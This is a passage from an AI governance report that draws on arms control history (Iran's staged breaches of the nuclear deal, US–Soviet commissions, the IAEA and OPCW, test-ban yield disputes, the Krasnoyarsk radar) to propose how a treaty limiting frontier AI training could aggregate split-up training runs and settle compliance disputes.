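Suppose each small step gains the violator 1, the penalty is 20, and the chance of detection is 50%. If the rule is clear and detection leads to a response 80% of the time, the expected penalty is 8, well above the gain. If the rule is vague and the chance of a response falls to 5%, the expected penalty is 0.5, so every step is worth taking. Even perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 1, the same as the gain. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better detection can't make up for a rule that is rarely enforced.

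### Red lines in AI deterrence

Some writers expect governments to restrain each other's AI projects by threat, with or without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

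Critics have focused on what would trigger the sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that states couldn't monitor them. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* makes the same objection and adds that states have a limited view of each other's AI work. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

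*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. That is plausible if the rival makes a sudden dash, but less convincing if it gains a little every month, because attacking a data centre is an enormous response to any one month's progress. In Maass's terms, a regime whose main penalty is sabotage has a very high *r*, the condition that most favours slicing.

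Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say a red line should be something states can monitor, communicate clearly and connect to an action they want to prevent. Their example is training a model that reaches an advanced level of hacking ability. This threshold tracks danger well, but two governments could argue for months about whether a particular model had reached it.

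Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines would work. One pointed out that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Trustworthiness probably matters more when small steps add up to a violation, because governments will respond to a small step only if they agree that it happened, and both sides can at least add up the computing operations.

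### Iran's five steps

Iran's departures from the 2015 nuclear deal show how a state can exceed a series of limits without provoking a decisive response. Under the deal, Iran restricted its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. A year later, Iran began abandoning its commitments one or two at a time.

| Date | What Iran stopped observing | Limit in the deal |
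|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | Caps on stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water | 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride; 130 tonnes of heavy water |
| 7 July 2019 | Cap on enrichment level | 3.67% |
| 6 September 2019 | Limits on centrifuge research | A few advanced machines, for testing |
| 5 November 2019 | Ban on enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | None for 15 years |
| 5 January 2020 | Cap on the number of working centrifuges | 5,060 |

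The steps came 60 or 61 days apart. Each time, Iran gave the remaining parties about two months to restore the economic benefits it had lost, then went further. It argued that paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal let it suspend commitments when others broke theirs, and said it would reverse every step once it got sanctions relief.

The United States responded to the May announcement with sanctions on Iran's metals industry, and after the November step it ended a waiver for civilian work at Fordow. But it had already reimposed its heaviest sanctions, so it had little left to threaten. France, Germany and the United Kingdom rejected Iran's legal argument and issued warnings, but did not trigger the deal's dispute procedure until 14 January 2020, after the fifth step.

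That procedure could have brought back all the earlier UN sanctions, which would probably have ended the deal the three governments were trying to save, so they held back. By November 2020 Iran had about 12 times the permitted stock of enriched uranium, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The UN sanctions returned in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

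Iran's case is a poor analogy for a secret AI project because Iran announced its steps and let IAEA inspectors measure them. It wanted the other parties to notice so that it could bargain for sanctions relief. The main limits were also clear numbers, and nobody disputed that Iran had enriched uranium beyond the 3.67% limit. Vagueness played a bigger part in the dispute over the Soviet SS-25 missile. Iran also had a real grievance, which made the Europeans more patient than they might have been with an unprovoked violation.

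Those differences make the outcome more worrying for an AI agreement. Iran's rivals had a clear rule and nearly perfect detection, and they still let five steps pass because using their one strong penalty would have hurt them too much. A developer hiding small training runs would benefit from the same reluctance to punish, as well as from secrecy and perhaps an ambiguous rule. A violation would also be harder to reverse, because a developer can copy a trained model to any number of drives, while Iran could dilute its uranium or ship it abroad.

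### One hundred runs below the reporting line

Suppose a developer takes an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and trains it on 47 billion tokens. This takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the 10²² at which the MIRI draft requires a report. The developer then does 99 more runs of the same size, each starting from the saved result of the last. Splitting the work this way reduces quality by almost nothing, because developers routinely stop long runs and restart them from a saved copy.

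The developer never has to report anything, even though the runs total 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the draft's ceiling for post-training and more than four times what DeepSeek used for R1 and its precursor. At the rental price used earlier, each run costs about $11,000 and the whole series about $1.1 million.

The cap on unmonitored hardware slows this down. A single cluster of 16 H100s would need 1.8 years at full speed, or 4.5 years at 40% utilization. Ten such clusters, which would cost about $5 million, could do the same number of operations in under six months. Each run starts from the result of the previous one, so the developer couldn't divide the runs among the clusters and would have to use distributed training across all ten, with some loss of quality.

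Scher and colleagues anticipated this kind of evasion with chips. Article V forbids the parties from splitting up a cluster to keep it below the monitored size, or rotating small groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The draft has no equivalent for training runs. Articles II and IV lack a rule for adding up runs, and none of the other 13 articles supplies one. Article IV exempts runs below the reporting line from oversight, so this developer could claim a right to carry out each of its hundred runs.

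An accuser's best reply probably rests on Article II, whose definition of a training run includes "curriculum training". This means training a model on a planned sequence of material, often from easy to hard. The accuser could argue that the hundred runs are stages of one curriculum and therefore a single illegal run. The developer would answer that it planned each run separately. The draft's technical body could propose a clearer definition, but the United States or China could veto the change.

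This ambiguity would waste much of the inspectors' work. If they had an independent 2% chance of noticing each run, they would have an 87% chance of noticing at least one of the hundred. But any run they noticed would be a lawful one of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and they would have no obvious grounds to ask about the others.

### Ways to add up the runs

The parties could keep the running total described earlier for each model and its descendants, starting on the day the agreement takes effect so that it excludes the original training of existing models. Each model's total would include any training done after that date on the earlier versions it came from. The developer in the example would then need approval during the second run and would break the ban during the twelfth.

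The count should cover only a model's own line of descent, not every model derived from the same base. Otherwise, 12 strangers who each spent 9 × 10²¹ FLOP on the same popular open model would together exceed the ceiling, and the twelfth would break the law without knowing the others existed. If a developer merges several versions, the training of all of them should count.

The main burden is record-keeping. Anyone who publishes a modified model would also have to publish its training history, and hobbyists would often forget or get it wrong. Inspectors can usually tell from a model's parameters which model it was derived from, but not how much computation was used to modify it. The parties could let anyone who uses a model without a history assume a modest default figure for that computation, unless they had reason to know that the true figure was higher.

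The rule could instead use a rolling annual total, so that a developer must report once all its training over any 12 months passes 10²² FLOP. This is easier to check, because inspectors need only the developer's chip logs and don't have to trace which earlier models each model was built from. The period should roll forward daily, because with calendar years a developer could train up to the threshold in December and again in January without reporting.

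An annual total for each developer also catches harmless work. A university whose 50 students each train an unrelated small model with 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP would reach 1.25 × 10²² and have to report. The rule also has to treat companies under common control as one developer, or people will set up a new company for every few runs. An annual total can't replace the ban, because a developer could add just under 10²³ FLOP to the same model every year. It is probably best to use the annual total for reporting and the total for each line of descent for the ban.

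*A wider gap between the reporting and ban thresholds.* In the MIRI draft, the ban threshold for post-training is ten times the reporting threshold. If developers had to report runs above 10²¹ FLOP, someone avoiding reporting would need 112 runs of 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to exceed the ban threshold, instead of 12 runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

More runs give inspectors more chances to notice one, but smaller runs are harder to notice. If the chance of noticing a run falls in proportion to its size, from 2% to 0.2%, the chance of noticing at least one stays at about one in five. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations need less computation. A wider gap mainly helps with developers who report, because inspectors get more warning before a project nears the ban. It would also bring projects costing about $1,300 under the rule, so it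 would be tolerable only if the smallest projects could file a short notice instead of getting approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

A safe harbour is a set of conditions that protects anyone who meets them from being accused. For example, a developer could be protected if it had added less than 10²² FLOP to a model in total and kept its logs. Small developers would know whether they were protected, and governments couldn't harass them over a pattern that merely looked suspicious. The drawback is that evaders would also know exactly what limit to stay under, so the limit should apply to a cumulative total and never to the size of one run.

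American banking law shows what can go wrong. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, adding together the transactions they know one person made that day. Splitting up deposits to avoid a report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money was legally obtained. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year. The tax authorities later seized money from small businesses because their deposits fitted the pattern. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general found that most of the seizures in a sample involved legally obtained money. An AI agreement can avoid some of these problems by requiring proof that the runs fed into the same model, a much stronger link than their size and timing.

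### Responses that grow with the total

An aggregation rule lets the parties establish that a violation has happened, but they still have to be willing to respond. Maass recommends making each step harder and more burdensome for the aggressor at the outset, instead of relying on a threat of war afterwards, so that the aggressor has to decide whether to escalate. An AI agreement could do this by fixing the responses in advance and linking them to the cumulative total. The table applies a possible schedule of responses to the hundred-run example.

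| Unreported training added to one model | Reached during | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Run 2 | The developer explains the runs and hands over its logs |
| 3 × 10²² FLOP | Run 4 | Inspectors visit and test the model, and training on it stops |
| 10²³ FLOP | Run 12 | The developer gives up the model and moves its chips to a monitored facility |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Run 34 | The other parties restrict trade with a state that let the work continue |

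The mildest response matters most, because its cost must be low enough for a government to use it every time. In the earlier example, sanctions costing 10 units were not worth imposing in response to a step worth 1. A request for logs that cost 0.4 units and had the same 50% chance of working would save 0.5 units on average, so it would be worth making even if the victim expected no further steps.

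The MIRI draft already lists similar responses. Article XI mentions extra monitoring, giving up hardware and sanctions, and Article XII extends to sabotage and military strikes. But the draft doesn't link any of them to the size of a violation. The Executive Council must agree by consensus on Article XI measures. A single party can take Article XII actions, which the council reviews, but the draft calls them a last resort. Every response would therefore need a new political decision, which is the situation that helped Iran.

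A fixed schedule has its own weakness, because violators know in advance what response each step will bring. A developer who knows that using 2 × 10²² FLOP will bring only a request for logs may treat that amount as permitted. The responses should therefore take away what the developer gained, although confiscating a model does little good if someone has kept a copy. The most severe responses are also the least credible, and so the least likely to deter violations, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept automatic trade restrictions on itself.

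Schelling suggests another partial remedy. A country that can't respond to every small trespass may still discourage them if it has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. Unpredictable audits would be a safe way to apply this between nuclear powers, where unpredictable punishment would be reckless. The draft's challenge inspections are too scarce for this, since each party faces at most 20 a year, but asking for logs takes much less effort. If auditors chose 5% of small-cluster owners at random each year, a developer that took 4.5 years over the hundred runs would have about a one in five chance of having to produce its records. The audits would miss anyone whose chips the auditors didn't know about.

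## How arms control bodies have settled technical disputes

A government accused of breaking an AI agreement will often dispute the facts, the meaning of the rule, or both. Under arms control treaties, such disputes often go to standing bodies. The table compares the private commissions that Washington and Moscow used with three international bodies: the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the Joint Commission of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

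| | US–Soviet and US–Russian commissions | IAEA | OPCW | Iran deal's Joint Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | Officials from the two parties | A Board of 35 governments | An Executive Council of 41 governments | Iran, six other governments and the EU |
| Who decides | Both parties, by agreement | The Board, usually by majority vote | The Council, usually by two-thirds | All members by consensus, or five of eight on inspectors' access |
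| Evidence | Each side's intelligence, and later inspections and data exchanges | Inspectors' findings and governments' intelligence | Declarations, inspections and laboratory samples | Mainly IAEA reports |
| What stays secret | The proceedings | Most inspection data | Sensitive business and military information | The proceedings |
| On deadlock | The dispute continues or a party leaves | The Board can go to the UN Security Council, where five governments have vetoes | The full conference can act, or refer grave cases to the UN | UN sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted |

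Governments make the final decision in every column, even where independent inspectors collect the evidence.

### Private talks between two powers

The Standing Consultative Commission was the first of the US–Soviet commissions and later handled the SS-25 dispute. Under the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and staff to at least two sessions a year, and either commissioner could call another. The commission had no neutral chair and no vote. It could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. The CIA did not release the minutes of a June 1974 meeting, *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), until 2003.

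Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, a former commissioner, described the commission's work at a closed hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). When American intelligence noticed something suspicious, a group of officials from several agencies studied it and the president decided whether to raise it. If he decided to, the commissioner asked the Soviets to explain, without revealing how the United States knew. By 1979 the Americans had raised eight questions and the Soviets five. The table shows how six of these questions ended.

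| Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|
| New Soviet silos might hold extra missiles | The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and the US accepted this in 1977 after gathering more intelligence |
| The Soviets might be testing an air-defence radar for use against missiles | The Soviets denied it, and the activity stopped soon afterwards |
| The Soviet SS-19 missile was too big to count as "light" | The US found no violation, because the two sides had never agreed on a definition; they wrote one into SALT II |
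| The Soviets were late in dismantling 41 old launchers | The Soviets admitted the delay before the US raised it, and set a new date |
| A net over a Soviet test silo could hide changes to it | The Soviets said the rule didn't apply, then removed the net |
| American shelters over missile silos hid the work inside | The US denied a breach, made the shelters almost 50% smaller in 1977, and stopped using them in 1979 |

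In three of the six cases, the accused government denied any breach and then changed what it was doing. Privacy probably made this easier, since neither side had to explain a retreat to its public. Graybeal told the senators that private talks let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the agreement was collapsing.

Both witnesses had reasons to present the commission favourably. They had run its American side, and the Carter administration was trying to get SALT II through the Senate. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had accused the Soviets of violating earlier treaties flagrantly and repeatedly. Graybeal thought Laird had "stretched the facts considerably" and knew of only one clear violation, the late dismantling, which broke the commission's procedures.

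An agreement needs clear definitions of what it restricts, but Graybeal warned that too much detail can invite the other side to design around a limit. The ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles, banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" without saying exactly what that meant. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most American complaints under the treaty involved ambiguities of this kind, and the two governments settled them by writing agreed statements. A vague clause is therefore less risky when a standing body can clarify it, provided both sides want an answer.

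Three later treaties kept the private format but gave the commissioners better evidence through on-site inspections and data exchanges. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, set up a Special Verification Commission. START I (1991) had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START (2010) had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. New START also let either side ask its commission how the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic weapon. A similar power would be useful for AI, where methods change every few months.

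None of these commissions could force a settlement. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and eventually said the missile's range was 480 km, just below the banned range. The treaty's commission discussed the missile in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, so the commissioners had no agreed way to check the range. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

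The New START commission stopped working for political reasons. Russia had complained for years that it couldn't confirm that the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes. In November 2022 Russia postponed a session at short notice, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. This left the commission unable to handle disputes, because it needed both parties to attend.

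### Inspectors who report to a council

The IAEA separates fact-finding from decisions about compliance. Its inspectors compare a state's declarations with measurements and samples, and its Director General reports serious discrepancies to the Board. The Board can find a state in non-compliance, tell it to correct the problem, and report it to the Security Council. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, a three-member panel can arbitrate disputes, but not the Board's findings of non-compliance.

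North Korea's case shows how strong technical evidence can be. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio between the two shows when the plutonium was separated. Samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors pointed to several separations over several years. The agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and its Board saw American satellite photographs of them in a closed session.

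North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. The agency had detected the discrepancy within a year of its first inspections, but the political bodies couldn't get inspectors into the sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

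A majority vote prevents the accused state from blocking a finding. In June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. But a divided vote also lets the accused state describe a technical judgment as political, as Iran did.

Under the milder of two OPCW procedures, any member can ask another to explain a doubtful situation, and the other must answer within ten days. If the answer isn't good enough, the Executive Council can ask for more and have experts examine the matter. The procedure doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In October 2021, 45 governments used it to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

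The stronger procedure is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Inspectors must get inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of arriving at the point of entry.

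Under "managed access", the accused state can protect its secrets by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and letting inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. An AI laboratory would want the same protections, but inspectors could not do their job there with the computers logged off.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. Governments may fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear the accused, or that the accused would demand one in return. The power to request one may still deter violations, but nobody can measure that effect. For an AI agreement, a modest request that governments use could be more useful than a drastic one that no case ever seems serious enough to justify.

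Voting has also let the OPCW act despite some members' objections. In 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation the power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, despite Russian opposition. In 2021, they suspended Syria's voting rights. A two-party commission could not have taken either step, because the accused party would have had to agree.

### A commission with a deadline

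The Iran nuclear deal set deadlines to keep disputes over inspections from dragging on. If the IAEA asked to visit a suspicious site and couldn't agree on terms with Iran within 14 days, the Joint Commission had 7 days to recommend a solution, and Iran had 3 more to carry it out, for a total of 24 days. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four were one vote short. Drafters should check that a voting rule still works after a member leaves.

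Broader complaints followed a longer timetable:

1. The Joint Commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint.
2. Foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board then had 15 days, and the two could work at the same time.
3. The commission had 5 days to consider the board's opinion, which was not binding.
4. A party that remained dissatisfied could notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote on keeping the UN sanctions lifted.

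The whole process could take as little as 65 days. In the last step, sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to stop them, so any permanent member could ensure their return by vetoing that resolution. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, which lets a permanent member protect an ally from sanctions. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to other penalties, such as the automatically falling compute limit suggested earlier.

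The members could extend the early deadlines by consensus. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure in January 2020, and ten days later the EU's coordinator announced that everyone had agreed to take more time. The complaint stayed open for years. The three governments went to the Security Council in August 2025. The resolution to keep sanctions lifted failed, so the sanctions returned, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the result.

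The deal also left some doubt about who could complain. In 2020 the United States tried to bring back the sanctions two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members objected. An agreement should state whether a party keeps its right to complain after it withdraws.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a single numerical limit of 150 kilotons, but it was hard to enforce because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could directly measure the explosive force, or yield, of the other's underground tests. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviets of "likely" violations.

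Monitoring a test takes three steps: detecting the event, establishing that it was an explosion, and estimating its yield. According to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, the first two were easy at this size and the third was "remarkably contentious". Seismologists estimated yield from the strength of the waves that reached distant instruments, using a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

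The values of *a* and *b* depend on local geology. The rock deep under the American site in Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. Commonly used values are 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton test there would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Using the Nevada formula for that magnitude would give a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

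American officials did correct for the difference, but critics thought the correction was too small. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that failing to account properly for the two sites had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. With a larger correction, the seven biggest Soviet explosions came out almost identical in size and close to 150 kilotons, as if the government had designed its tests to fit a limit. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the statistical studies and reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that they found the Soviet tests consistent with compliance.

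Even an unbiased formula would have produced apparent violations. Suppose an estimate is within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time, and a country carries out ten tests of exactly 150 kilotons. Each test has about a 21% chance of being estimated at more than 200 kilotons, and there is about a 90% chance that at least one will be. The negotiators had partly foreseen accidental excesses and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

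*Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a US technical report, treated a judgment on compliance as a combination of technical findings and policy choices. The technical part is the probability that a test exceeded the limit. The policy choices are how probable a violation must be before a government acts, and how much a violation of the suspected size would matter. Analysts who agreed on the seismic evidence could therefore still disagree about whether to accuse the Soviet Union of a violation.

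The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the Soviets had broken the limit and that the treaty did not guarantee verification. Later studies make the accusation look weak, but the criticism of the treaty was sound. The original protocol required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, which would have helped calibrate the formula, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not ratify the treaty, partly because of doubts about verification, so neither side received the data that might have resolved those doubts.

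New negotiations on measuring yield began in November 1987 and led to the Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both teams used seismic instruments and a close-range "hydrodynamic" method, in which technicians lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments recorded how fast the cable shortened, which indicated the yield.

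The experiment gave both sides explosions that they had measured together, though it didn't prove that every past Soviet test had been legal. They then wrote a new protocol allowing each to monitor the other's larger tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the protocol allowed seismic monitoring of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and credits the experiment with making ratification possible in December 1990. By then the dispute had lasted so long that the solution was hardly needed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier, and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

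An inspector who estimates the compute used in a training run from chip-hours and an assumed utilization faces much the same problem as the seismologists. Agreeing on the conversion and testing it together before anyone makes an accusation would be far easier than doing so 14 years later.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The next dispute was over a radar that American satellites photographed under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. Nobody doubted that it existed, and measurement played almost no part in the dispute. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from the time, described the radar as 479 feet long and more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia. It faced northeast, across Soviet territory.

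The ABM Treaty allowed radars that give early warning of a missile attack, but only on the edge of a country and facing outward. A radar deep inside the country might also help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty prohibited. Radars for tracking objects in space could stand anywhere, and the Soviets said their radar at Krasnoyarsk was for space tracking. The dispute was therefore about the radar's purpose, since the same building could be legal for one use and illegal for another.

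The Reagan administration at first called the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" a violation, then dropped the qualification. The Standing Consultative Commission discussed the dispute but did not resolve it. Some American critics of the administration agreed that the radar's location was illegal but thought its importance was exaggerated. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* noted that the radar would fill the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage, a purpose the treaty allowed at other locations. Three American congressmen visited the unfinished site in 1987 and doubted that it was suitable for directing a missile defence. Their visit reduced the fear of a secret defence system, but the radar's location was still illegal.

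The Soviets made a counter-charge in a paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, which cited a large new American radar at Thule in Greenland, outside US territory. The United States said it was modernising a radar that was already there when the treaty was signed. Because each side had a disputed radar, each had something to trade but also a reason to delay.

In August 1988, a five-yearly review of the treaty ended in a quarrel. The United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the Soviets dismantled the radar. It also threatened to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to leave the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*).

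Moscow then looked for a way to give up the radar without admitting a violation. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a Soviet offer to turn it into a centre for another use. In October 1988 the Soviet government handed it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A West European ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", because the Americans were determined to make the Soviets admit a major violation and the Soviets were determined not to. The U.S. Department of State's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* listed options that would help Moscow save face, such as a joint statement supporting the treaty or a space facility on the same site, but every option required dismantling the radar.

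The dispute ended when Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev decided that a treaty reducing nuclear weapons was worth more than the radar. In September 1989 he offered to dismantle it without conditions. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar after all, built there for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Dismantling began in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

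The U.S. administration had been right from the start that the radar was illegal, and its domestic critics had correctly suspected that the radar's purpose was fairly ordinary. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1989) complained that Moscow had lied for six years and that people had accepted the admission as good news. The Soviets lost the radar but faced no other obvious penalty for the lie.

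### What counts as a zero-yield test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans "any nuclear explosion" without defining one. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) explains that the negotiating states understood the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. A reaction is supercritical when each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split, so the reaction grows. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, in which the average is below one and the reaction dies out.

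The name "zero yield" is slightly misleading, because a subcritical experiment can also release a little nuclear energy. The boundary between subcritical and supercritical experiments is exact in physics but very hard to detect from outside. A supercritical experiment just above the boundary, called a hydronuclear test, can release less energy than the ordinary explosives that set it off. It would still breach the ban, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP (2026)).

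Governments have not always defined a nuclear test the same way. According to Small Wars Journal, the United States adopted its zero-yield policy only in 1995, and had previously called some very small explosions "experiments". The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* points out that the choice of label can turn a dispute about definitions into one about intent. Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same problem if a developer called a training run an "evaluation".

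American accusations became more definite over several years. In 2020 the United States said that Chinese activities raised "concerns" about the zero-yield standard, but it did not find a violation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) again accused Russia of conducting supercritical tests. It mentioned no such tests by China, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Russia and China have denied the charges.

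On 6 February 2026 a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had hidden its explosions by "decoupling", or setting them off in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock. China called the charge groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

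The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its director, Robert Floyd, said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. He said these events were far smaller, and that nobody could determine their cause from the network's data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a weak signal from the region of China's test site that could have come from an explosion. It said some natural earthquakes produce similar signals, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

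Setting off an explosion in a rock cavity, known as decoupling, increases the uncertainty. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton explosion would look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Instruments can sometimes detect explosions that small near a known test site, but identifying them is harder.

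An on-site inspection in 2020 might have helped, because inspectors could have searched for radioactive gases that a nuclear explosion leaves in the ground. One of the most useful, argon-37, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so almost none would have remained by the time of the accusation. The Polish think tank PISM (2026) also considers the dispute hard to resolve objectively after so much time.

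The treaty allows such inspections if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. But that council doesn't exist yet, because the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China are among those that haven't, so neither party to the dispute has accepted the procedure that could test the accusation.

The two governments have since tried quieter methods. The Arms Control Association reports that US officials have held mid-level talks with China on nuclear testing alongside meetings of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 2026 they also discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The United States also set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests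 (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)).

### When these bodies work

Scholars disagree about how much a dispute body can achieve without punishing violations. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments usually break treaties because the rules are ambiguous, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances change, and that deliberate cheating is less common. If they are right, persistent questioning and better definitions should solve most problems. The early record of the Standing Consultative Commission fits their argument well.

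George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is often high because governments sign treaties that require little of them. When a treaty requires a government to give up something it badly wants, the government is more tempted to cheat, and the treaty needs stronger enforcement. A ban on frontier AI development would require a great deal, so this objection applies to it more than to most treaties. The commission's successes also came largely on minor matters, such as nets, shelters and late paperwork, and it did not resolve the far more important SS-25 or Krasnoyarsk disputes.

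Political scientist Fred Iklé's 1961 article *After Detection—What?* described another weakness. A government that detects a violation may hesitate to respond because its evidence is disputed, its allies are reluctant, or it still values the agreement. A private commission can make it easier to hesitate, because governments can send the complaint there. The commission's critics had a fair point about this, since construction at Krasnoyarsk continued for several years while diplomats talked.

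Privacy seems to help most while a government can still explain itself or back down easily. Once an accusation is public, as with Krasnoyarsk, backing down is harder. But permanent secrecy would prevent legislators and other parties from judging whether the body works. Graybeal favoured private talks during a dispute and reconsidering whether to publish the results. Buchheim told senators that the executive branch informed congressional committees of any specific understandings. An AI commission could likewise inform legislators and publish a short account of each closed case after a fixed delay.

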